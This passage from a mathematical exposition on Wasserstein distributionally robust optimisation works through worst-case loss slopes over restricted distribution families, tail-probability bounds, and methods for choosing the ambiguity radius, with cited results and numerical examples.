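and the smaller terms are at most cρ²/2 in size. In the earlier case with loss x² and centre N(0, 1), the gradient is 2x, its root mean square is 2, and c is also 2. The exact robust loss was (1 + ρ)² = 1 + 2ρ + ρ², so the error there is as large as the bound allows.

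Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, prove the expansion under weaker conditions. For W2 they need a continuous gradient that grows no faster than linearly in x. They also cover the training problem, in which the modeller chooses a new model for each radius. To first order this freedom gains nothing: the best achievable robust loss rises at the same rate as that of the model that was optimal at radius zero. (If several models tie at radius zero, the one with the smallest slope counts.)

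### The slope over a family

Suppose the adversary can choose only from a family M that contains the nominal distribution. The members of M have parameters η = (η₁, …, η_k), and the nominal distribution is at η₀. Let g be the gradient of the expected loss with respect to η at η₀. A small parameter change δ then changes the expected loss by about gᵀδ.

The radius limits the Wasserstein distance, so the next step is to find how far a parameter change moves the distribution. Li and Zhao (2019), in *Wasserstein information matrix*, supply the conversion:

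W2(Q at η₀ + δ, Q at η₀)² = δᵀGδ + smaller terms.

G is the matrix of their title, and it does for the Wasserstein distance what the Fisher information matrix does for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the Gaussians on the line, with the mean and standard deviation as parameters, G is the identity, in agreement with the closed formula for their distance. (In several dimensions the distance between Gaussians is more complicated.)

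To first order, then, the adversary maximises gᵀδ subject to δᵀGδ ≤ ρ². A Lagrange multiplier gives δ = ρG⁻¹g/√(gᵀG⁻¹g), and hence

L_M(ρ) = nominal loss + ρ√(gᵀG⁻¹g) + smaller terms.

This needs an invertible G, and it needs every member of M near the nominal distribution to have parameters near η₀.

The formula has a geometric reading. Changing η_i slightly makes the mass at each point x flow with some velocity v_i(x). Raising the mean of a Gaussian gives every point velocity 1, and raising its standard deviation gives x the velocity (x − m)/σ. In terms of these flows,

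g_i = E[∇ℓ(X)·v_i(X)] and G_ij = E[v_i(X)·v_j(X)].

These are the quantities in a least-squares regression of the loss gradient on the velocities v₁, …, v_k, without an intercept. The restricted slope √(gᵀG⁻¹g) is the root mean square of the fitted values, so the restriction replaces ∇ℓ with its projection onto the directions in which the family can move. The squared ratio of the restricted slope to the full slope is the share of the gradient's mean square that the regression explains.

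Most of this argument already appears in papers with other aims. Nylöf, Nietert and colleagues (2026), in *An Accelerated Proximal Gradient Method for Wasserstein Space*, prove that the gradient of a smooth functional within a family is the projection of its ordinary Wasserstein gradient, provided the family's possible directions form a closed linear space. Their aim is to fit approximate distributions quickly, and they give explicit projections for Gaussians, products of independent components and rotationally symmetric distributions. Sauldubois and Zhang (2026), in *Projected McKean–Vlasov Dynamics for Entropic Weak Optimal Transport*, come closest to the slope of a restricted robust problem. They derive it, without a full proof, as the length of a projected gradient for joint distributions with fixed marginals. The step from Li and Zhao's matrix to √(gᵀG⁻¹g) comes from the Lagrange calculation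 above and is not a theorem in any of these papers.

The matrix G matters when the parameters have overlapping effects. For uniform distributions on an interval (a, b), with nominal interval (0, 1), Li and Zhao find that G has ⅓ on the diagonal and ⅙ off it. If the loss is x³ on a bounded range of data that extends a little beyond the interval, moving the left end changes the expected loss at rate ¼ and moving the right end at rate ¾. The restricted slope is then √1.75 ≈ 1.32, and the full slope is √(E[9X⁴]) = √1.8 ≈ 1.34. The slopes are nearly equal, even though the family has only two parameters, because the derivative of the loss, 3x², is nearly linear on the unit interval.

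### When a restriction saves nothing

A projection is never longer than the original vector, so gᵀG⁻¹g ≤ ‖∇ℓ‖². In statistics, this is the Wasserstein–Cramér–Rao inequality, also due to Li and Zhao. There ℓ is an estimator instead of a loss, and its mean squared gradient measures how much adding a little noise to the data changes the estimate. *Wasserstein-Cramér-Rao Theory of Unbiased Estimation* (2025) calls this quantity the estimator's sensitivity and characterises the models in which an unbiased estimator can attain the lower bound.

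Equality in the bound means that the restriction does not tighten the robust loss to first order. Nishimori and Matsuda (2025), in *On the attainment of the Wasserstein-Cramer-Rao lower bound*, show when this happens for one-parameter families. The function x attains the bound if and only if the family is a location family, whose members are shifted copies of one distribution, and x² attains it if and only if the family is a scale family, whose members are stretched copies. So for the loss x², assuming that the data follow a Gaussian or Laplace distribution with mean zero and unknown scale does not tighten the robust loss to first order.

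The same holds in several dimensions. Nylöf and colleagues show that the Gaussians can move in every direction of the form Ax + b with A symmetric, and the gradient of any quadratic loss has this form. This includes the squared-error regression loss (y − β·x)², which is quadratic in the data (x, y). If the nominal distribution is Gaussian and the adversary may move both features and labels, restricting the adversary to Gaussians does not lower the slope. The restriction also makes no difference at larger radii, because the worst case in the dual formula is a linear stretch of the nominal distribution and is therefore Gaussian.

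### Three losses at a Gaussian centre

Other losses behave very differently. With centre N(0, 1), the slopes for three losses are as follows.

| Loss | Whole ball | Gaussians, mean and scale free | Gaussians, only the mean free |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| x⁴ | 15.49 (see below) | 12 | 0 |
| sin(3x) | 2.12 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

The figures for the whole ball are root mean square gradients. For x⁴, the gradient is 4x³ and E[X⁶] = 15, which gives 4√15 ≈ 15.49. For sin(3x), the gradient is 3cos(3x) and cos²(3X) averages almost exactly 1/2, which gives 3/√2 ≈ 2.12.

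For the Gaussians it is easiest to write down the expected loss under N(m, σ²) and differentiate at m = 0, σ = 1. The three expected losses are

m² + σ²,
m⁴ + 6m²σ² + 3σ⁴, and
sin(3m)·exp(−9σ²/2).

Their derivatives in (m, σ) are (0, 2), (0, 12) and (3e^(−4.5), 0), where 3e^(−4.5) is about 0.033. Because G is the identity, each slope is the length of its pair.

The projections explain the differences. The gradient of x² is 2x, which is exactly the flow produced by a change of scale. For x⁴, the best straight-line fit to the gradient 4x³ is 12x, which explains 60 per cent of the squared gradient. The Gaussian adversary can push the outer points outwards, but not as disproportionately far as would do the most damage. The gradient of sin(3x) changes sign about every unit of distance, so the most damaging move sends some points right and their neighbours left. A Gaussian can only shift or stretch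 as a whole, so nearly all of the harm cancels. Because the restriction to Gaussians leaves the slope unchanged for x² but cuts it by 98 per cent for sin(3x), no single reduction of the ball's radius would reproduce its effect for every loss.

The entry of 15.49 for x⁴ is only the size of a gradient, not the slope of the robust loss. The gradient of x⁴ grows faster than linearly, so the loss fails the condition of Bartl and colleagues. The loss also grows faster than the squared transport distance, so the robust loss over the whole ball is infinite at every positive radius, as it was for x² with a W1 ball. Over the Gaussians, the robust loss is 3(1 + ρ)⁴, which is finite and has slope 12 at ρ = 0.

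The two figures become comparable if the loss follows x⁴ only up to |x| = 10 and is linear beyond that, continuing along the tangent. A standard Gaussian puts practically no mass beyond 10, so the figures are still 15.49 and 12, and both are now true slopes. However, the slope of 15.49 is accurate only at very small radii. At radius 0.2 it gives an increase of 3.1, but moving 1/5,600 of the mass from near zero to 15 already adds 5.3.

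### Independence and fixed marginals

Some restrictions concern how variables depend on each other. Let X and Y be independent standard Gaussians under the nominal distribution, and let the loss be xy. The gradient is (y, x), so the full slope is √2.

Suppose first that the adversary may change the distribution of either variable but must keep them independent. According to Nylöf and colleagues, the projection for such product families replaces each component of the gradient by its average given that component's own variable. Here the averages of Y given X and of X given Y are both zero, so the slope falls from √2 to zero. The adversary can still raise the expected loss to at most ρ²/2 by shifting both means. At radius 0.5 that is 0.125, compared with about 0.75 over the whole ball. If the distribution must instead look the same in every direction, E[XY] is zero for every member of the family,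 so the adversary cannot raise the expected loss at any radius.

Suppose instead that each variable must remain a standard Gaussian but the two may become dependent. Giving them a correlation r raises the expected loss from 0 to r. The standard deviations along the two diagonals of the plane change from 1 to √(1 + r) and √(1 − r), so for small r the squared distance moved is about r²/4 + r²/4 = r²/2. The expected loss therefore rises by √2 per unit of distance, the same slope as with no restriction. To first order, fixing both marginals does not reduce the robust loss, whereas fixing independence removes the whole increase. A modeller worried about joint losses should therefore be wary of assuming independence merely because it lowers the robust loss.

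Sauldubois and Zhang study fixed marginals with an "adapted" Wasserstein distance, meant for data that arrive in two stages. The adversary must move the first variable based only on its own value, but can use both values to move the second. For one-dimensional variables, their projection sets the first component of the gradient to zero and subtracts from the second component its conditional mean given the second variable. For the loss xy, this leaves (0, x), whose root mean square is 1.

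### Families of displaced distributions

How much of the slope a family keeps depends on whether its parameters can move mass in the direction that increases the loss, not on how many parameters it has. Nendel and Sgarabottolo (2022), in *A Parametric Approach to the Estimation of Convex Risk Functionals*, consider families in which each member is obtained from the nominal distribution by moving every point x to x + v(x), for some displacement v. If the available displacements can approximate every displacement of finite average transport cost, the worst case over the family equals the worst case over the whole ball to first order.

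A single known loss requires far fewer displacements. For W2 and a smooth loss ℓ, the paper shows that it is enough to include the multiples of ∇ℓ, which form a one-parameter family. For sin(3x), this family consists of the distributions of X + 3t·cos(3X). Its slope is 2.12, compared with 0.033 for the two-parameter Gaussian family.

The result also holds when the nominal distribution is a training sample. In the exact worst case around a sample, the adversary may have to split one point between two destinations, but Nendel and Sgarabottolo find that at small radii, keeping every point whole gives the same worst-case loss to first order. They also allow losses with kinks, using a direction of steepest ascent where there is no gradient. Their main results use a general penalty on distance, with the Wasserstein ball as a special case.

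They wanted to compute the worst case over the ball. Searching over displacements with a neural network approaches it from below, and by the theorem little is lost at small radii. The same theorem implies that this restriction does little to make the robust loss less pessimistic at small radii, because if the network is flexible enough to displace data in any direction, the robust loss over the resulting family still has the full slope.

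### Constraints on the mean

Sometimes the modeller knows the mean of the data and little else. Let every distribution in the ambiguity set have the same mean as the nominal one. The adversary's average displacement must then be zero, so it can no longer exploit the part of the gradient that is the same everywhere. Nendel and Sgarabottolo prove that, for W2, the slope becomes

√(E‖∇ℓ(X) − E[∇ℓ(X)]‖²),

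the standard deviation of the gradient instead of its root mean square. For the loss x the slope drops from 1 to 0. For x² at N(0, 1), whose gradient already averages zero, it stays at 2.

A call option, for example, gives its holder the right to buy an asset at a fixed strike price, so the seller loses any excess of the asset's final price over the strike. If the asset is worth 1 today and interest rates are zero, pricing rules require the final price to have mean 1. Bartl and colleagues use the Black–Scholes model as the nominal distribution, in which the logarithm of the final price is Gaussian. With a volatility of 0.2 and one year to run, the probability of ending above a strike of 1.2 is 0.156. The loss has gradient 1 above the strike and 0 below it, so the slope of the robust loss is √0.156 = 0.395 over the whole ball and √(0.156 × 0.844) = 0.363 with the mean fixed.

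Traders usually consider only changes of volatility within the Black–Scholes family. The option's value then changes at a rate of 0.287 per unit of volatility, a figure known as Vega. Bartl and colleagues plot Vega and their own slope for a range of strikes. The curves have similar shapes, but theirs is higher, which they attribute to the risk of leaving the log-normal family. One unit of volatility corresponds to a Wasserstein distance of about 1.04 here, so Vega is 0.276 per unit of Wasserstein distance. Most of the reduction from 0.395 to 0.276 therefore comes from assuming the log-normal shape, and only about a quarter from knowing the mean.

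A *martingale constraint* is much stronger because it fixes the mean separately at every point. Mass that starts at x may spread out, but its average position must remain x, so the adversary can only add mean-zero noise to the data. The average of ∇ℓ(X)·D is then zero for every permitted plan, so the first-order term disappears. Nendel and Sgarabottolo show that what remains is ρ²/2 times an average of the loss's greatest upward curvature. They attain this to leading order by moving each point x by v(x) or −v(x) with equal probability. If the loss is concave, such noise cannot raise its average, so the robust loss does not increase.

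For the loss x² with centre N(0, 1), noise of mean square ρ² raises the expected loss from 1 to 1 + ρ². At radius 0.5 the expected loss is therefore 1.25, compared with 2.25 for the unconstrained adversary, which stretches the data to N(0, 1.5²). The constraint also changes the distance, which becomes the smallest root-mean-square displacement over plans that only add noise. By that measure, N(0, 1.5²) is 1.12 from the centre instead of 0.5.

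### Beyond very small radii

The adversary can raise the loss even when the slope at ρ = 0 is zero. For example, when only the mean of the Gaussian is free, the robust loss for x² is 1 + ρ². At radius 0.5 this gives the 1.25 found earlier, while an estimate based only on the slope would give 1.

The gap can be much larger for sin(3x). At radius 0.5, the slope of 0.033 predicts a restricted robust loss of 0.017, but the actual worst Gaussian is roughly N(0.26, 0.57²), with an expected loss of 0.16, almost ten times as much. Narrowing alone does not raise the expected loss, which is zero for any Gaussian centred at zero. But a narrow Gaussian no longer averages over several waves, so shifting its mean raises the expected loss far more. The slope at the centre misses this effect because it measures only how fast the loss can increase there, and that rate grows as the Gaussian narrows.

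For the whole ball there is a better approximation. Sauldubois (2026), in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, derives the next term in the expansion. For an expected loss on the line and the W2 distance, it is

(ρ²/2)·E[ℓ″(X)·ℓ′(X)²] / E[ℓ′(X)²],

which is the curvature of the loss averaged with more weight on the points that move furthest. The proof assumes, among other things, that the loss is strongly concave and that its gradient stays away from zero. The loss x² has neither property, but there the formula gives ρ², which happens to be exact. In a numerical example, Sauldubois finds that the straight-line approximation departs noticeably from the true robust loss once the radius exceeds 0.25, while the second-order one remains close. The formula describes the whole ball, so it would not have caught the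 error for sin(3x) over the Gaussians.

### A tail probability at radius 0.1

Many applications concern the probability of a rare event, for which the loss jumps from 0 to 1. It has no gradient at the jump, so the theorem on the full slope does not apply. However, both worst cases are easy to calculate for a single threshold and radius. Suppose the event is x > 3, the nominal distribution is N(0, 1) and the radius is 0.1. The nominal probability of the event is then 0.135 per cent.

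Under N(m, σ²) the event has probability 1 − Φ(k), where k = (3 − m)/σ and Φ is the distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The adversary wants the smallest k for which m² + (σ − 1)² ≤ 0.01. All pairs (m, σ) with the same k lie on a straight line, whose distance from the centre (0, 1) is (3 − k)/√(1 + k²). The smallest attainable k puts this line at distance 0.1:

3 − k = 0.1·√(1 + k²), so k = 2.711.

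The worst Gaussian has mean 0.035 and standard deviation 1.094, and the probability is 0.34 per cent.

Over the whole ball, the adversary moves the nearest points first, as with the four-point sample, so everything between some level t and 3 moves to just above 3. With φ for the standard Gaussian density, the budget is used up when

∫ from t to 3 of (3 − x)²φ(x) dx = 0.01.

The integral equals 10·[Φ(3) − Φ(t)] − (6 − t)·φ(t) + 3φ(3), which reaches 0.01 at t = 2.026. The worst-case probability is therefore the nominal probability of exceeding 2.026, which is 2.1 per cent. This is about 16 times the nominal probability of exceeding 3, whereas the worst Gaussian gives 2.5 times that probability.

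At smaller radii the restriction removes an even larger share of the increase in probability. Near the threshold the density is about φ(3), so moving a strip of width h up to the threshold adds φ(3)h to the probability and roughly φ(3)h³/3 to the mean squared distance moved, which can be at most ρ². The increase over the whole ball is therefore proportional to ρ^(2/3), which has infinite slope at ρ = 0. Over the Gaussians it is proportional to ρ, with slope φ(3)·√10 = 0.014. At radius 0.01 the worst-case probabilities are 0.37 per cent over the ball and 0.15 per cent over the Gaussians, so the increase over the ball is about 16 times as large, compared with ten times at radius 0.1.

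Restricting the family makes the most difference for remote events. Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, show for transport costs of order one that if the nominal distribution has a heavy tail, the worst-case tail over the ball decays at a rate that depends on the transport cost but not on how fast the nominal tail decays. The result is similar with a Gaussian centre and W2. For the event x > 10 at radius 0.1, the same two calculations give a worst-case probability of 0.025 per cent over the whole ball, reached by moving a small amount of mass more than six standard deviations, and about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ over the Gaussians. The second figure comes almost entirely from the assumption that the tail is Gaussian, which no sample of ordinary size could check that far out.

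## What the radius means and how to set it

The tail probabilities at radius 0.1 mean little without a reason for choosing that radius. The radius could allow for sampling error, because the nominal distribution P̂ comes from a finite sample and differs from the true distribution P. Or it could allow for a change in the data, because the model will face another distribution P′ after conditions have drifted or an attacker has tampered with the inputs.

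### Sampling error and change

An allowance for sampling error should shrink as the sample grows, but an allowance for later changes in the distribution should not. If a thermometer may drift by 0.3 degrees after installation, collecting more readings beforehand won't prevent the drift. When both allowances are needed, r for sampling error and s for change, they add. If P̂ is within r of P, and P is within s of P′, then by the triangle inequality a ball of radius r + s around P̂ contains P′.

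Gao (2020), in *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, notes that work on adversarial training and domain adaptation, including that of Sinha and colleagues, keeps the radius fixed as the sample grows. Work on generalisation from a sample instead studies how fast the radius may shrink. The natural rate for comparison is n^(−1/2), where n is the sample size, because the average loss on a sample has an error of that order. Kuhn and colleagues describe a result by Blanchet and Shapiro that uses this comparison. If the radius shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), the robust method soon behaves like ordinary training. If it shrinks at that rate, the method adds a penalty comparable in size to the sampling noise, and if it shrinks more slowly, the penalty becomes much larger than the noise.

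### The coverage argument

The usual case for a small radius and a restricted family runs as follows.

1. The true distribution P belongs to the family M.
2. The modeller fits a member P̂ of M to the sample, and with probability 95 per cent P̂ lies within a small distance r of P.
3. So with that probability, a ball of radius r around P̂ contains P, and P is in the ambiguity set.
4. The restricted robust loss L_M(r) is the largest expected loss over this set, so it is at least the true expected loss.

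The conclusion holds for every model at once, because whether the set contains P does not depend on the model's parameters. The modeller can search through a million models, pick the one with the lowest restricted robust loss, and still be 95 per cent confident that its expected loss under P is no higher than that figure, despite the optimiser's curse. If P is not in M, the argument fails because the set cannot contain P.

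For Gaussians on the line, r can be calculated from the errors in the sample mean and sample standard deviation. Their standard errors are σ/√n and about σ/√(2n), and the two errors are independent. The squared W2 distance between the fitted Gaussian and the true one is the sum of the squared errors, so a radius of about 2.15σ/√n contains the true Gaussian with 95 per cent probability. With σ = 1, a radius of 0.1 is therefore right for about 460 observations.

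The whole ball around the fitted Gaussian also contains P at this radius. In the tail example, with fitted distribution N(0, 1) and radius 0.1, the worst probability of exceeding 3 was 2.1 per cent over the whole ball and 0.34 per cent over the Gaussians in it. If P is Gaussian, both figures are valid upper bounds with the same confidence. So the radius is small because the family is used to fit the centre, and restricting the adversary to the family then lowers the bound without reducing coverage. A modeller who only partly trusts the family might still prefer the whole ball, since it also contains distributions that are nearly Gaussian.

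### Sample size and dimension

Without a family to fit, the centre is the raw sample, and covering P becomes much harder as the dimension d of the data grows. It takes about (1/ε)^d sample points to put every part of a unit cube within ε of one, so n points achieve a distance of about n^(−1/d). Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use a theorem of Fournier and Guillin for W1, which shows that if P has light tails and d is above 2, a radius of order n^(−1/d) covers P with any chosen probability. Kuhn and colleagues add that this rate is essentially the best possible in general, and that halving the radius takes 2^d times as much data, or 1,024 times as much in ten dimensions.

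A mean and a covariance matrix are far easier to estimate. Nguyen and colleagues measure the error in both with the Gelbrich distance, which is the formula for the W2 distance between Gaussians applied to any two pairs of mean and covariance. They prove that for data with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, the distance between the sample's pair and the true pair is at most

(c₁ + c₂·log(1/η))/√n

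with probability at least 1 − η. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the true mean and covariance, on how spread out the tails are, and on the dimension. For heavier tails, the sample mean and covariance can give way to more robust estimators that keep the n^(−1/2) rate.

The table compares the two rates for n = 10,000 with all constants set to one. Its last column gives the actual root-mean-square Gelbrich error when the data are standard Gaussian.

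| Dimension d | Raw sample, n^(−1/d) | Mean and covariance, n^(−1/2) | Actual error in mean and covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.019 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.061 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.51 |

The last column shows how much the constants matter. The mean contributes d/n to the squared error and the covariance about d(d + 1)/(4n). Both terms grow with d because there are more entries to estimate. Nguyen and colleagues call their bound dimension-free, which is true of its rate in n, but the radius itself depends on d.

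The constants also matter when the ball is centred on the raw sample. In 100 dimensions, a new draw from the standard Gaussian P typically lies about 11 from the nearest of 10,000 sample points. Any transport plan between P and the sample must move mass at least that far on average, so W2 between them is at least about 11. But the sample points are only about 10 from their mean, so a ball large enough to contain P also contains the distribution with all its mass at the sample mean, and the modeller must guard against a future in which every data point is the same. With a fitted Gaussian as the centre, the distance to P is 0.51.

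Even in low dimensions, the W2 distance between the sample and P can shrink slowly as the sample size n grows. Suppose P puts half its mass at 0 and half at 1. In a sample of 10,000, the share at 1 is typically off by 0.005, and that mass must move a distance of 1. The W1 distance is then 0.005, but the W2 distance is √0.005 ≈ 0.07, which shrinks only as n^(−1/4).

Covering P through its mean and covariance also has a drawback. As n grows, the radius goes to zero, but the set of Nguyen and colleagues still contains every member of the family with the right mean and covariance. If the family is the Gaussians, only P is left, but a larger family leaves many other distributions. For example, when the mean is known to be 0 and the variance 1, the largest possible probability of exceeding 3 is 0.135 per cent for a Gaussian, 2.5 per cent for a distribution known only to be symmetric with a single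 peak, and 10 per cent if nothing is known about the shape. Weaker assumptions about the family make it easier to cover P, but the set is then so large that the bound may be of little use.

### Bounds without coverage

If the ball contains P, the robust loss bounds the true expected loss. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the bound can also hold when the ball does not contain P, and that the smallest radius that works often shrinks much faster than the radius needed for coverage.

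To see why, take one smooth loss ℓ and standard Gaussian data in any dimension. By the Poincaré inequality for Gaussians, the variance of ℓ(X) is at most ‖∇ℓ‖², the mean squared length of the gradient, so the average loss on n points has a standard error of at most ‖∇ℓ‖/√n. The robust loss with radius ρ exceeds that average by about ρ‖∇ℓ‖. For large n, a radius of 1.64/√n therefore puts the robust loss above the true expected loss in about 95 per cent of samples. With 10,000 points, this radius is 0.016 in any dimension, whereas in 100 dimensions the ball needs a radius of at least 11 to contain P. The smaller ball misses P by a wide margin, but it usually contains distributions under which the expected loss is at least as high as under P.

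Gao turns this idea into a theorem. Its main assumption is that P satisfies a *transportation-information inequality*, meaning that W2(Q, P) is at most √(τ·KL(Q, P)) for some constant τ and every distribution Q, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For one loss with a Lipschitz gradient, a radius of √(τt/n) then gives an upper bound with probability about 1 − e^(−t), up to a remainder of order 1/n. For a standard Gaussian, τ is 2 in every dimension, so the radius is about 0.024 at 95 per cent confidence and n = 10,000.

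That radius is for a model fixed in advance. Choosing among K models replaces t by t + log K, so a million candidates raise the radius to 0.058. For a model with k continuous parameters, Gao's simplest result gives a radius of order √(k/n), up to a logarithmic factor, which depends on the number of parameters but not on the dimension of the data. Gao also proves sharper results for particular classes, including linear prediction, where the radius depends less on the size of the model or not at all.

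Gao's remainder is small, but it means that the robust loss is not strictly an upper bound. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, remove it. They assume that the data lie in a bounded convex set, with P away from its edge, and that the losses are bounded and twice differentiable, with well-behaved derivatives. The mean squared gradient must also stay above some positive number for every candidate model. Then there is a minimal radius ρ_n of order n^(−1/2) such that, with high probability, the robust loss at a larger radius ρ is at least the expected loss under every distribution Q with

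W2(P, Q)² ≤ ρ(ρ − ρ_n).

This formula covers both meanings of the radius. If ρ_n is 0.02 and the modeller sets ρ = 0.1, the robust loss allows for sampling error and for any later shift of up to √(0.1 × 0.08) ≈ 0.089. The radius also has an upper limit of roughly half the critical radius. Beyond the critical radius, the adversary can move all of P to the worst points of some candidate loss, so that model's robust loss equals its maximum loss regardless of the data.

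Without these assumptions, the robust loss can often fall below the true expected loss, as the distribution with half its mass at 0 and half at 1 shows. Let the loss be 3x² − 2x³ between 0 and 1, which rises from 0 to 1 and is flat at both ends. The sample average loss is the share of points at 1, with a standard error of 0.005 when n is 10,000. Since the loss is at most 3x² and is already at its maximum at 1, an adversary with radius 0.02 raises the average by at most 3 × 0.02² = 0.0012. The robust loss is therefore below the true expected loss in about 40 per cent of samples. Gao's inequality fails here because moving a small share δ of the mass from one atom to the other gives a squared distance of δ but a divergence of only about 2δ². The gradient condition of Azizian and colleagues also fails because the gradient is zero wherever P has mass.

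Data in well-separated clusters come close to this case, and in practice it may be hard to tell whether such conditions hold. In *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, Le and Malick (2024) raise this problem with earlier results and prove exact bounds for arbitrary transport costs and a wide range of losses, including those of neural networks with non-smooth activations.

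Gao describes another approach, by Blanchet and others, in which the ball need only contain some distribution whose best model is also best under P, rather than P itself. For the loss ‖X − θ‖², the best θ is the mean, so shifting the whole sample by the error in its mean gives a suitable distribution. For the 100-dimensional Gaussian with 10,000 points, that shift is about √(100/10,000) = 0.1. This approach gives a confidence region for the best model, though the theory holds only as n goes to infinity.

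So high dimension alone is no reason to restrict the family, at least for smooth losses and well-behaved data. But a guarantee based on coverage holds for every loss, including the discontinuous losses used to express tail probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues note that the results without coverage concern expected losses and may not carry over easily to other measures of risk, such as quantiles of the loss.

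The gradient argument also does not work for a restricted adversary around a raw sample average. Under N(0, 1), the loss sin(3x) has a standard deviation of 0.71, so its average over 10,000 points has a standard error of 0.007. An adversary confined to Gaussians adds only 0.0007 at radius 0.02, because its slope on this loss is nearly zero. Adding that amount to the sample average would cover only about a tenth of that standard error. The argument works if the nominal loss also comes from the fitted Gaussian, because errors in the fitted parameters then change the nominal loss by at most about the restricted slope times the distance between the fitted and true Gaussians.

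### Why not just shrink the whole ball?

If the whole ball is too pessimistic, shrinking it can match the restricted set's worst-case value for any single loss, but the matching radius depends on the loss, as the slopes for different losses implied. For the Gaussians within 0.1 of N(0, 1), the matching radius is still 0.1 for x², but it is 0.0145 for the probability of exceeding 2, 0.008 for the probability of exceeding 3 and 0.002 for sin(3x).

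The purpose of robust optimisation is to choose between models, and this difference can reverse the choice. It would only be an inconvenience if the modeller wanted a number for one model. Suppose the choice is between a model with loss 1.5x and one with loss sin(3x). Both have expected loss zero under N(0, 1). Their robust losses are as follows.

| Loss | Whole ball, ρ = 0.1 | Whole ball, ρ = 0.5 | Gaussians, ρ = 0.1 | Gaussians, ρ = 0.5 |
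|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| sin(3x) | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.0045 | 0.16 |

For the loss 1.5x, the worst case shifts the whole distribution by ρ. The shifted distribution is still Gaussian, so the restriction changes nothing. For sin(3x), the unrestricted adversary moves each point towards the nearest peak. The robust loss is about 2.12ρ for small ρ and reaches its maximum of 1 at a radius of 0.605, when all the mass is on the peaks.

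A modeller who uses the whole ball therefore picks 1.5x at every radius up to 2/3, where 1.5ρ reaches 1, while one who uses only the Gaussians picks sin(3x) at every radius. If the restricted radius is 0.5, for example, no smaller whole ball gives the same ranking as the Gaussians. A whole ball of radius above 2/3 does, but only because the robust loss of sin(3x) has by then reached its maximum of 1.

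The safer model depends on how the inputs might change. If they come from an instrument whose readings may all shift or stretch together, sin(3x) is safer because its ups and downs mostly cancel. If an attacker can see each reading and nudge it separately, 1.5x is safer, and the Gaussian restriction understates the risk of using sin(3x).

### Tuning the radius on data

Theoretical radii are usually too large to use. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give three reasons why this is true of the coverage radius: the constants in the theorem are loose, the robust loss can be a valid bound even when the ball does not contain P, and the formula does not depend on the particular sample. They recommend choosing the radius from the data instead.

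The simplest way to set the radius is to hold out part of the sample, train a robust model on the rest at each of several radii, and keep the radius whose model has the lowest average loss on the held-out part. In k-fold cross-validation, the sample is split into k parts and each is held out in turn. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn then average the k chosen radii and retrain on the full sample. With five folds, each training set has 80 per cent of the data, so if the ideal radius shrinks as n^(−1/2), the average is about 12 per cent too large for the full sample, which hardly matters. If the centre is a fitted Gaussian, it has to be refitted to the training data in each fold, or the held-out points will have influenced it.

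They tested this on simulated portfolios of ten assets, with a W1 ball and 200 simulated data sets for each sample size. As the radius grew, the loss on new data first fell and then rose. The *reliability*, meaning the share of data sets in which the robust loss was at least the true loss of the chosen portfolio, climbed steeply towards 1 near the radius where the loss on new data was lowest. Choosing the radius by performance sometimes reduced reliability, so the radius that gives the best portfolio may not give a trustworthy bound on its loss.

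A modeller who cares about the bound can choose the radius with a bootstrap. The modeller draws, say, 50 new samples with replacement from the original one, each of which leaves out about a third of the points. For each candidate radius, the modeller solves the robust problem on every new sample and checks whether the robust loss is at least the average loss on the points left out. The modeller then uses the smallest radius that passes this check in at least 95 per cent of the samples. This method targets reliability directly, but the result is an estimate and has no finite-sample guarantee.

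Sometimes the radius changes the bound but not the best decision. In the newsvendor problem, the steepest slope of the loss as a function of demand is the same for every order quantity. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn observe that, with a W1 ball and no limits on demand, the robust loss is then the average loss plus a constant that is the same for every order. The best order is therefore the same at every radius, so cross-validating performance can't distinguish between radii, but the bootstrap can still set the bound.

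Neither method can set the radius needed to protect against a change in the distribution. Held-out points come from the same distribution as the training points, so testing on them shows the benefit of protection against sampling error but makes protection against drift look unnecessary. To account for drift, the modeller needs data from other conditions, such as earlier years or other sites, or a judgement about what might happen.

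### Equal radii are not equal protection

Comparing models built from two ambiguity sets is rarely fair when the sets are simply given the same radius. As with the earlier four-point sample, the same radius leaves a Gaussian adversary less room around a raw sample than around a fitted Gaussian. Dimension matters too, since moving each of 100 coordinates by 0.05 gives a W2 distance of 0.5. The definition of the radius also varies. Azizian and colleagues put a factor of ½ in front of the squared distance, so a radius of 0.1 in their paper is 0.14 in the convention used here.

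For sampling error, a fairer comparison tunes each set separately for the same target and then measures the loss on new data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn compared the Wasserstein ball in this way with an ambiguity set based on a goodness-of-fit test, choosing each set's size parameter by the same procedure. The Wasserstein portfolios tended to do better on new data.

If the radius is a budget for change, the modeller can start from the changes that seem possible and give each set the smallest radius at which it includes them. Suppose the nominal distribution is N(0, 1) and the modeller worries that the mean could rise by 0.1 and the standard deviation by 20 per cent. Both the whole ball and the Gaussian set then need a radius of √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22, the distance between the two distributions. If the centre is instead a raw sample, the modeller has to measure the radius from the sample to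 N(0.1, 1.2²), and it will generally be different.

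## Independent and identically distributed components

So far the loss has depended on one random data point. In many problems it depends on several, such as the disturbances that hit a machine at successive time steps or the demands of a group of similar customers. Modellers often assume that these N quantities are independent draws from one unknown distribution P. Kharitenko and colleagues study an adversary that may pick any P close enough to a nominal distribution P̂, but all N components must be independent draws from that P. The family therefore consists of *product measures* with identical factors.

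The structured value of a loss ℓ(x₁, …, x_N) is

S(ρ) = sup { E[ℓ(X₁, …, X_N)] : X₁, …, X_N are independent draws from P, and W2(P, P̂)² ≤ ρ }.

Here ρ bounds the squared transport cost, not its root, so ρ = 0.25 corresponds to a W2 radius of 0.5.
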